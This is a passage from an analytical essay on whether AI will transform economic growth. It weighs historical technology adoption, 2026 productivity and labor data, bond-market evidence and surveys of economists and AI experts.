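However, these averages are a poor forecast of when AI will affect American growth. They include poor countries that adopted technologies long after rich ones did. They also measure only when a technology arrives in a country, and electric motors were in American factories for decades before they raised productivity much. And Comin and Hobijn found that countries have adopted newer technologies faster. A forecaster who uses the 45-year average should shorten it for a recent technology in a rich country, then add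 some time for firms to reorganize. The studies don't establish how large either adjustment should be.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the remark to a piece in the *New York Times Book Review*. American labor productivity growth did slow, from 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 percent between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

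Part of the explanation is that firms didn't yet have many computers. David and Wright cite estimates that computing equipment provided less than 2 percent of the services firms got from their durable equipment in 1979, and about 5 percent in 1985. Even very productive computers couldn't add much to national output at that scale.

Another part may be measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from making products to redesigning the business around new software. Its measured output falls by about 10 percent while hours worked stay the same, so its productivity appears to fall by the same amount. But the redesign is valuable too, and the national accounts mostly omit it. When the redesign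 later raises output, no recorded investment accounts for the gain, so productivity growth looks higher than it is.

After correcting for this kind of investment in computer hardware and software, they find that TFP was 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. The 2018 version by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson gives a gap of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, so the official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year between those dates. An error of that size could hide all of Acemoglu's predicted effect of AI, but not growth of 10 percent a year. The 2018 version also found that AI's own effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

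Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, and in 2000 Solow told the *New York Times* that computers were now visible in the statistics. Economists were slow to notice. Daly recalls that the data released in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, though later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suspected at the time that growth had picked up, because the official numbers didn't fit with firms' heavy investment in computers. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reran a statistical model using only data up to 1997 and still could not establish with confidence that a period of high growth had begun.

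The computer boom supports gradualists about the size of any acceleration, since Aghion and Bunel's estimate from that period is only 0.8 percentage points a year. It also shows that economists who wait for aggregate data will recognize an acceleration late.

### Alarms about machines and work

Trammell and Korinek recall Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that AI would be able to replace all human labor. Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, expected this within about 20 years.

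Worries about automation were common enough that in 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which included Solow. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, argued that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell below 4 percent that year.

Most economists had given a similar answer since the early nineteenth century, and so far work has not run out. Industrial production replaced so many blacksmiths that the 1900 census no longer counted them separately, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), but people found other jobs. Part of the reason, according to Rinehart, is that when machines make some goods cheaper, people have more to spend on services that still need workers. Cash machines also made bank branches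 cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

Introductory economics courses teach that it is a mistake, called the "lump of labor fallacy", to believe there is only a fixed amount of work to go around. Economists see correcting this mistake as part of their job, and some outsiders agree. Rinehart's essay responds to the technology writer Tim Lee, who asked for more economists to join discussions of superintelligence because people were predicting mass unemployment without thinking through the economics. Someone who learned about the fallacy as a student and has since seen several alarms prove false may well take a forecast of transformative AI for another one. This plausibly explains how economists' good record of doubting such alarms became part of their professional identity, though these examples aren't enough to establish how common the reaction is.

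The record also covers less than it seems to. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, which is a good reason to distrust AI researchers' timelines, but his error isn't evidence about what would have happened to the economy if he had been right. In every past case machines took over some tasks and left people plenty of others, so economists have never had to predict the effects of machines that can do everything. The past alarms were also mostly about jobs, and economists' record on growth is less impressive. They struggled to explain the slowdown after 1973 and recognized the acceleration of the 1990s only once it was well under way.

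### The longer record

Trammell and Korinek compare a chart of American income per person since 1820 with one of world output per person since 1500, which uses data compiled by the researcher David Roodman. Growth is roughly constant in the American chart and clearly accelerates in the world chart. They conclude that constant growth is "not a fact of nature" and may be a misleading guide to the future.

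One way to describe the acceleration is as hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the growing quantity becomes infinite after 2,000 years. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds that world output fits such a curve from AD 1000 to 1955, with no unusual acceleration at the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson instead divides history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own much faster growth rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, summarizes Hanson's 2000 paper as suggesting possible explosive growth around the middle of this century.

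An observer in 1750 who extrapolated from the recent past would have missed the Industrial Revolution. World output was growing by roughly 0.3 percent a year, and it later grew ten times as fast. But the acceleration was slow. If the tenfold rise took 200 years at an even pace, the growth rate went up by about an eighth each decade, from 0.30 percent to 0.34 in the first one. Someone who predicted each decade's growth from the last would have been nearly right every time, even though the same method used in 1750 to predict growth in 1950 would have given a figure far too low. So even the biggest exception to gradualism is compatible with gradualist ten-year forecasts. The main counterargument is the pattern Davidson describes, in which each tenfold rise is much quicker than the one before.

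The early data are a serious weakness. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so historians reconstruct it largely from estimates of population and of how far above subsistence people lived. Besiroglu, who argues that accelerations are something of a historical norm, concedes that such data can be unreliable. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Davidson and others explain the acceleration by population growth, and for most of the record the output figures come largely from population figures.

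A second problem is that the acceleration stopped. Since about 1955, world output has grown more slowly than the hyperbola implies. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reaches infinity on November 13, 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Extrapolating the long-run acceleration has therefore produced failed forecasts too. Davidson's account would explain this one, since it holds that falling birth rates broke a feedback loop that AI could restore. That account may be correct, but it rests on growth theory, and the historical series can't confirm it.

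William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of acceleration in economic data instead of extrapolating a curve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that he concluded growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away. Nordhaus's work appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, so its data can provide little evidence about recent AI.

### Which history to compare AI with

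Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and ask how often the outcome happened in it. This is difficult for AI because it belongs to several reference classes. The table shows the rough probabilities that some of them imply if a forecaster uses nothing else. The second and third rows use Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count so that a short run of failures doesn't imply a probability of zero.

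| Reference class | What happened | Naive forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US income per person since 1870 | About 2 percent a year | About 2 percent a year |
| Five general-purpose technologies since 1870 | None raised long-run growth | 14 percent chance that AI does |
| The same five plus steam power | One raised long-run growth | 25 percent chance that AI does |
| Shifts to faster growth in 10,000 years | Two, farming and industry | 0.2 percent chance per decade |
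| World output as a hyperbola | Growth rose with output until about 1955 | Explosive growth within decades |

Small choices about what to count can change the estimate a lot. Starting the list in 1870 leaves out steam, the general-purpose technology most closely associated with a lasting acceleration. A longer list without accelerations lowers the estimate, since 20 such technologies would imply a chance of under 5 percent. David and Wright worried that economists were already naming so many general-purpose technologies that history might not have been long enough for them all. Using a longer period doesn't automatically favor explosive growth either, since the last two rows cover the same 10,000 years and give nearly opposite answers.

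History mostly supports the gradualists' forecasts for the next ten years. Important technologies have taken decades to affect national output, and the only row that suggests otherwise extrapolates a curve that stopped fitting the data about 70 years ago. The lags have been getting shorter, which is a reason to expect AI to affect output faster than electricity did, but growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 would still be unprecedented. Besiroglu's best examples of very fast growth, the East Asian economies that grew by more than 10 percent a year, were catching up by using technology that already existed elsewhere.

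History is much less useful for later decades, or for AI that can do all human work. For these questions, economists' preference for the record since 1870 is partly a convention, though they have good reasons for it: the data are better and the economy is more like today's. But the record also shaped their models. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that output per person had grown at a roughly constant rate in the United States and Britain, and Trammell and Korinek note that much of growth theory has since used models that reproduce this pattern. A theorist trained on those models will tend to see constant growth as normal and acceleration as the claim that needs defending. Jones has admitted to a bias of this kind after a career spent studying steady 2 percent growth, yet he still expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years.

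Clancy and Besiroglu both know the history of automation but disagree about whether AI that automates the vast majority of human tasks would cause explosive growth. Clancy gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance, and Besiroglu gives it 65 percent. Clancy points out that people have been automating work for a century, with growing incentives to do so, and growth hasn't risen. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that past technologies justify a low starting probability, but they find it "very unlikely" that this argument rules out explosive growth, given what growth models imply about full automation.

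Clancy agrees about what the models imply, but doubts that they work so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain. The AI researcher in this debate therefore trusts economists' models more than the economist does. Clancy's caution is reasonable, since every model leaves things out and nobody can check which omissions would matter at 20 percent growth. People who build such models for a living also tend to develop this kind of caution.

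## What recent economic and market data show

Over the past year, AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than anything in the economic statistics. One good measure of this ability is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's result on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

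When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached about 16 percent in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest model had reached 41.3 percent by November, about twice the score of any other model in the comparison.

AI saves a client money only once it succeeds often enough to cover the cost of trying it. The average project in the index paid $600. Suppose an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $100. A client who tries the AI first, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, saves money only if the AI succeeds on more than 20 percent of projects. At 2.5 or 16 percent, trying the AI first costs more than hiring a freelancer for every project. At 41 percent, it cuts the client's average cost by about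 a fifth. If these costs are roughly right, most of the progress before the autumn of 2026 had no economic value for this kind of work, but further progress could have a lot.

The index covers self-contained projects that people can do remotely, so it leaves out physical work and most of what people do in an ongoing job. Its newest result is also too recent to have affected any published GDP figure.

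Adoption is much lower than these scores might suggest. AI Frontiers, citing Census Bureau data, reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors were using AI. Karpathy estimates that 20 million people use frontier-grade models professionally, which would be well under 1 percent of the world's workers. Neither number measures how much work AI does. A firm may count as a user because a few employees have a chatbot, and people may use one at work without their employer knowing.

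### AI investment and AI-driven productivity

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). This is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect, but quarterly growth is very noisy. It was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. In 2026, it was 2.5 percent in the first quarter and 2.2 percent in the second, according to *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (Financial Express, 2026). Over the latest four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3 percent.

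AI affects these figures in two ways that are easy to mix up. Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive. This spending has been large. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent. Forecasts like Acemoglu's are about the other effect, in which AI lets people produce more from the same labor and capital.

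Even the spending on AI equipment adds less to GDP than it seems to, because much of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP, which subtracts imports, doesn't change. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. It wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back, when the same equipment had added a similar amount under investment or inventories. But the estimate does show that the boom in equipment spending can't explain much of the quarter's 4.3 percent growth.

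Labor productivity is a better place to look for AI's effect on output. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

| Period | Growth in US labor productivity, percent a year |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
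| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6 |

Productivity has grown 0.7 points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. That is ten times the effect Acemoglu expects from AI and about equal to the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range. But almost half of the period since late 2019 came before ChatGPT's release. Annual productivity growth has also fallen since 2024, while AI agents went from completing almost none of the freelance projects to two-fifths of them. If AI were already the main cause of the faster growth, one would expect productivity growth to have risen as the agents improved.

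The statistics can't rule out a small effect either. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.4 percent, which the bureau has since revised to 2.1 percent. Acemoglu's forecast effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to detect in data with revisions of that size. The figures would look the same whether his forecast was exactly right or several times too low.

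### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effects on employment might appear in particular occupations before they appear in national totals. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI. According to the summary of their 2025 study in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers saw little effect. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a revised study with more data, which found that the gap for young workers had grown to 19 percent but that there was still no widespread displacement.

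These two findings are compatible because the group is small. If people aged 22 to 25 are about 7 percent of the workforce and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap comes to less than 0.3 percent of all employment. The gap is also relative, so it can grow because other employment rises. It doesn't mean that firms dismissed 19 percent of these workers, because much of the gap may come from reduced hiring.

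The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but other things changed in the same years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Danish data, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring junior workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* suggests that changes in demand, in how firms organize work or in the supply of workers could cause such declines.

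The Danish result doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause of lower junior hiring. Firms that haven't adopted AI might still hire fewer juniors because they expect to use it later, or because their customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot. But an explanation that applies whether or not a firm uses AI is hard to test, and the Danish study is the more direct test of the two.

Davis (2026) finds that employment in American sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there haven't fallen. If AI were replacing workers in general, weaker demand for them should eventually push wages down. Steady wages fit better with AI doing the work of beginners while making experienced workers more valuable, which would also explain why the American decline in employment is concentrated among the young. But steady wages would fit equally well with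 a hiring slowdown that has little to do with AI, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable in 2025. Labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Models of automation predict a falling labor share, but the share had been falling for years before generative AI, so the record low adds little evidence of an effect from AI. Based on the labor data as a whole, AI has more likely than not had some effect on entry-level hiring. These findings are consistent with gradualism, because new technologies have often removed particular jobs without changing aggregate growth.

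### What interest rates imply about expected growth

People who expect transformative AI are mostly making claims about the future, which GDP and employment data don't cover. Bond markets offer evidence of what investors expect. In an essay from early 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors thought transformative AI was coming soon.

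The argument is that people save less if they expect to be rich. Someone who knows their income will be ten times higher in a few years has little reason to put money aside now and a good reason to borrow. If everyone feels this way, there are many borrowers and few lenders, so interest rates rise. The same happens if people expect to be dead. The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer having things now (including because they may not be alive later), g is the expected growth rate, and σ is how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. If growth is 2 percent but investors also see a 5 percent chance each year that AI kills everyone, ρ rises to about 6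 percent and the interest rate to 8.

The essay also calculates how much different probabilities of transformative AI should add to the rate on a 30-year bond. In these calculations, transformative AI has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30 percent a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 |
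| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45 percent by 2043 | 3.0 |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13.0 |

At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US bonds was 1.6 percent, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. The yield has since doubled, to 3.19 percent on November 23, 2026, a figure given in *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German financial site. The article puts the real yield at 2.78 percent for ten-year bonds and 2.58 percent for five-year bonds. A few days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at the highest real yield in any such auction since 2002.

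AI probably caused only a small part of the 1.6-point rise since 2022. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and think inflation and government deficits matter more, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If the same share applied to the rise since 2022, AI would account for about 0.3 points, which would imply a less than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, according to the table. If AI had caused the whole rise, the implied chance would be somewhat more than 20 percent. Both estimates assume that investors gave transformative AI no chance in 2022.

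Even that fifth is uncertain, because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, which pushes up interest rates regardless of what investors believe about growth in the 2030s. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how bond investors react to AI news. It examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that counted as good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. By the formula above, this would imply that investors were lowering their expectations of growth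 or of extinction, which would be an odd response to faster progress.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Yields could also fall because AI makes the future more uncertain. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that greater uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more in case things go badly. A worker who reads about a new model and worries about losing their job may save more even while expecting the economy to boom. AI news can therefore move rates in either direction, so Andrews and Farboodi treat the size of the reaction, rather than its direction, as a sign that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

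### How much to trust the bond market

Chow and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses of the interest-rate test. Rates would not respond to faster growth if people cared only about being richer than others, since growth that raised all incomes equally would leave their relative position unchanged. New goods are a more serious problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI makes existing goods abundant, a rich person has little use for another dollar, but if it invents a treatment that adds 50 years to a healthy life, people have a strong reason to save for it. Some growth would surely be of the second kind, so the formula would overstate how much rates should rise.

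Another possibility is that only a few people expect to gain. Chow and his coauthors answer that interest rates depend mostly on wealthy people, who would be the ones getting richer. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that unequal gains could raise rates further. In his model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labor it controls. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, far above actual rates.

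Uncertainty about timing weakens the test more than most of these objections do. Suppose growth will be 2 percent for 20 years and then 30 percent for ten. If investors are sure of this, the 30-year interest rate is about 12 percent. If they are sure growth will stay at 2 percent, the rate is about 3 percent. If they think the two paths are equally likely, it is only about 5 percent, because money in 30 years is worth most to people if the boom never comes, and bond prices therefore depend mainly on that possibility. So a rise of only two points is compatible with even odds of explosive growth in the 2040s. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't expect such growth in the next ten years, but much weaker evidence about what they expect in later decades.

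Investors could also be wrong. The usual reply is that anyone who knew better could make a fortune. Chow and his coauthors estimate that a three-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion, and a trader who had bet against those bonds would collect part of that. But a trader may have to wait years for other investors to agree and can lose heavily in the meantime, and the bet never pays if AI causes a sudden catastrophe.

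Bond prices are only a partly independent check on economists' skepticism. Banks and investment funds employ economists, and the models that traders use to value long-term bonds often start from steady growth. If economists' training makes them expect growth near 2 percent, some of that expectation is probably in bond prices already. The market is still better evidence than another survey, because people lose money when they are wrong.

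### What GDP can miss

People who expect large effects from AI often respond to the productivity figures by arguing that GDP is a bad measure of AI's benefits. GDP adds up what people pay for things, so it is a poor measure of what they get for free or do for themselves. If someone writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, and saves the money, measured spending falls. If they spend the $500 on a weekend away instead, GDP stays the same, even though they now have both a will and a holiday.

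A similar problem affects software that firms write for their own use, because statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to produce. If AI cuts the work from 100 hours to 10, the recorded investment falls by roughly nine-tenths for an identical program. The firm may then write more software, but the statistics will still tend to understate the gain. Unrecorded spending on reorganization, which produces the J-curve, is a separate source of error.

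Growth estimates also depend on how prices are measured. To calculate real growth, statisticians subtract price increases from the growth in spending, and it's hard to measure the price of software that keeps getting better. Third-quarter GDP growth was first estimated at 3.4 percent and later revised to 4.3 percent, a change that The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes largely to new data on software prices. A technical change to one price series can apparently move a quarter's measured growth by more than most economists expect AI to add in a year.

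But mismeasurement probably can't hide very fast growth. For GDP to understate growth by ten percentage points in a $32 trillion economy, unrecorded benefits would have to rise by $3.2 trillion in one year, or more than $9,000 per American, and by even more the next year. It's hard to believe that free chatbots are worth that much. Understating growth by 0.3 points would take about $280 per person, which is quite plausible.

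### Which observations would separate the two views

AI Frontiers concluded in May that skeptics of a large effect were "winning on points", because adoption was slow and scientific productivity had not picked up. It added that people who predict explosive growth aren't making claims about 2026. Both statements are fair, which suggests that the aggregate data contain little evidence either way. An economist who expects steady growth might have given a 90 percent probability to productivity growth of around 2 percent this year, and someone who expects explosive growth in the late 2030s might have given it 80 percent. Observing 2 percent growth should then shift the odds toward the economist's view by a factor of only about 1.1.

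The same data fit forecasts of an immediate takeoff much less well. Nothing in the 2026 figures looks like the start of the 23 percent growth that GATE shows for 2027.

Anyone who assumed that AI's abilities would stay near their 2023 level, as Acemoglu did in his calculation, should have been very surprised by the index's rise from 2.5 to 41 percent in about a year. Moll and Imas had no reason to be surprised, because they already accept that AI is improving explosively. They expect bottlenecks to limit its effect on growth, so the index can't settle their disagreement with Amodei.

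A few years in which AI can do nearly all remote work would provide stronger evidence about bottlenecks. If firms used AI heavily in those years and productivity growth still stayed near 2 percent, that would be strong evidence against most models of explosive growth. Gradualists would find it hard to explain productivity growth above 5 percent across the whole economy for several years. American manufacturing sustained that rate in the 1920s, but the private economy as a whole did not. The evidence against gradualism would be especially strong if the gains extended to health care and construction, where regulation and physical work should slow AI the most.

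Research output could give an earlier signal, because in many models explosive growth depends on AI speeding up the discovery of new ideas. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether discoveries begin to increase with the computing power laboratories use instead of the number of scientists they employ. In May it found no obvious change in American patents per researcher. But patents take years to file and approve, so any effect of the AI systems of late 2026 will not appear in patent data for some time.

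## What surveys show about the size and source of the gap

Most of the forecasts discussed so far come from people who chose to publish one. Surveys are a better way to measure how far economists and AI experts disagree, because everyone answers the same question and the respondents include people who would not otherwise have shared their views.

In a talk at Stanford in October 2025, Besiroglu cited a survey of leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, the economists overwhelmingly expected growth of around 2 percent a year over the next century, and most gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 4 percent. Besiroglu contrasted them with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sees a 40 percent chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a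 star's energy, will exist by 2040.

### Growth economists before ChatGPT

Alma Mater's summary of the talk doesn't name the survey. The best match is one that the research institute Resources for the Future ran in 2019 and 2020. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) used that survey to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. A 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues is another candidate, but it asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, which give an 80 percent interval instead of a 90 percent one.

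The researchers spent about two hours interviewing each of ten experts on macroeconomics and growth whom other economists had recommended. Each expert estimated the median and four other percentiles for income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The experts also answered 11 test questions to which the researchers already knew the answers, and did well compared with experts in similar studies.

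Most of the experts' medians implied slower growth than in the past 100 years, so the experts were doing more than extrapolating from the twentieth century. Their combined forecast gave a 1 percent chance that long-run growth would exceed 4.4 percent a year and a 1 percent chance that it would fall below −0.6 percent. A statistical model fitted to data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 gave higher medians and wider ranges, although Rennert and colleagues consider its most extreme results implausible. The experts also considered technology, and most often named its rapid advance as the likeliest cause of high growth.

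These interviews predate ChatGPT, so the low forecasts can't be a reaction to the claims of today's AI companies. Growth economists already expected steady or slowing growth, whether because of the evidence or their training.

The survey is weaker evidence about extreme outcomes. The researchers excluded one expert's answers, which allowed for civilization-ending events, because those answers fell outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined forecast. That was reasonable for a study meant to guide climate regulation, but forecasts of transformative AI are largely about extreme outcomes. The sample was also small, at ten people, and the researchers gave all of them the same historical growth data before they answered.

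### The same questions for economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covers many more people and asks them about AI directly. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 coauthors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The coauthors include Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have written about transformative AI elsewhere, so the team is unlikely to have designed the survey to produce low forecasts. Respondents took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

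The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

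An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. AI experts gave them 38, 46 and 16 percent, so the two groups had almost the same expectations about AI itself. Superforecasters were slightly more skeptical and gave the rapid scenario 13 percent.

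The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
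| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The gap between the groups is far smaller than the gap between published forecasts. The groups agree almost exactly about the next few years. Even for the late 2040s, if AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, their median forecasts differ by less than two percentage points, and none is close to 30 percent.

The surveyed economists' growth forecasts are also higher than those of most official and private forecasters. Of nine other forecasts for the late 2020s, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a percentage point below the surveyed economists' forecast. These economists also expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year in the late 2020s, compared with 1.0 percent if AI progress is slow. The difference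 of 0.2 points is about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to annual TFP growth.

Some AI experts expect far more growth than the median. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, while the top quarter of economists forecast 4.5 percent or more. So some respondents do think like Amodei, but they are a minority even among AI experts.

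The 52 "AI experts" are also a broad group. Only 27 work in the AI industry, and the other 25 are policy researchers, mostly at think tanks. The survey is therefore better evidence that ordinary AI professionals roughly agree with economists than of how much economists' views differ from those of the people who run AI companies.

### The reasons economists gave

Respondents also had to explain their forecasts in writing. When economists explained why such capable AI would raise growth so little, they most often cited uneven and delayed adoption, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Others expected an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset some of the gains. Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has,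 according to the researchers' summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Their adoption forecasts are consistent with this. In 2024, people used generative AI in an estimated 3 percent of work hours. Even if progress is so rapid that by 2030 AI is better than people at most tasks and no more expensive, the median economist expects this share to be only 24 percent that year, rising to 62 percent by 2050.

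Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in the late 2020s, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had 15 years or more to reorganize around AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and the economists expect AI use to more than double over that time. Yet their growth forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

The economists may expect the largest gains between the late 2020s and the late 2040s, the only two periods the survey covered. A boom in the 2030s would therefore not appear in the results. Some respondents compared AI with the computer boom of the late 1990s and expected TFP growth to rise temporarily, then return to normal. If growth instead changes smoothly between the two periods, the economists' forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 will be about 40 percent larger with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

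This gain is very small by the standards of growth theory. In the earlier ten-task example, making half of all tasks costless multiplied output by between 1.3 and 2.7, even with a very low elasticity of substitution of 0.3. The economists' gain of 1.4 is near the bottom of that range, even though the rapid scenario describes AI that can do more than half of all tasks. To forecast so small a gain, they would have to expect very severe bottlenecks, large losses elsewhere in the economy, or firms leaving much of AI's ability unused. Some mentioned social unrest and mass departures from the workforce. The median economist expects labor force participation to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and people who stop working no longer add to GDP.

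Differences in expected adoption of generative AI don't explain why AI experts forecast more growth than economists do. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect people to use generative AI in 60 percent of work hours by 2050, and economists expect 62 percent. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent, yet they also forecast more growth than economists do.

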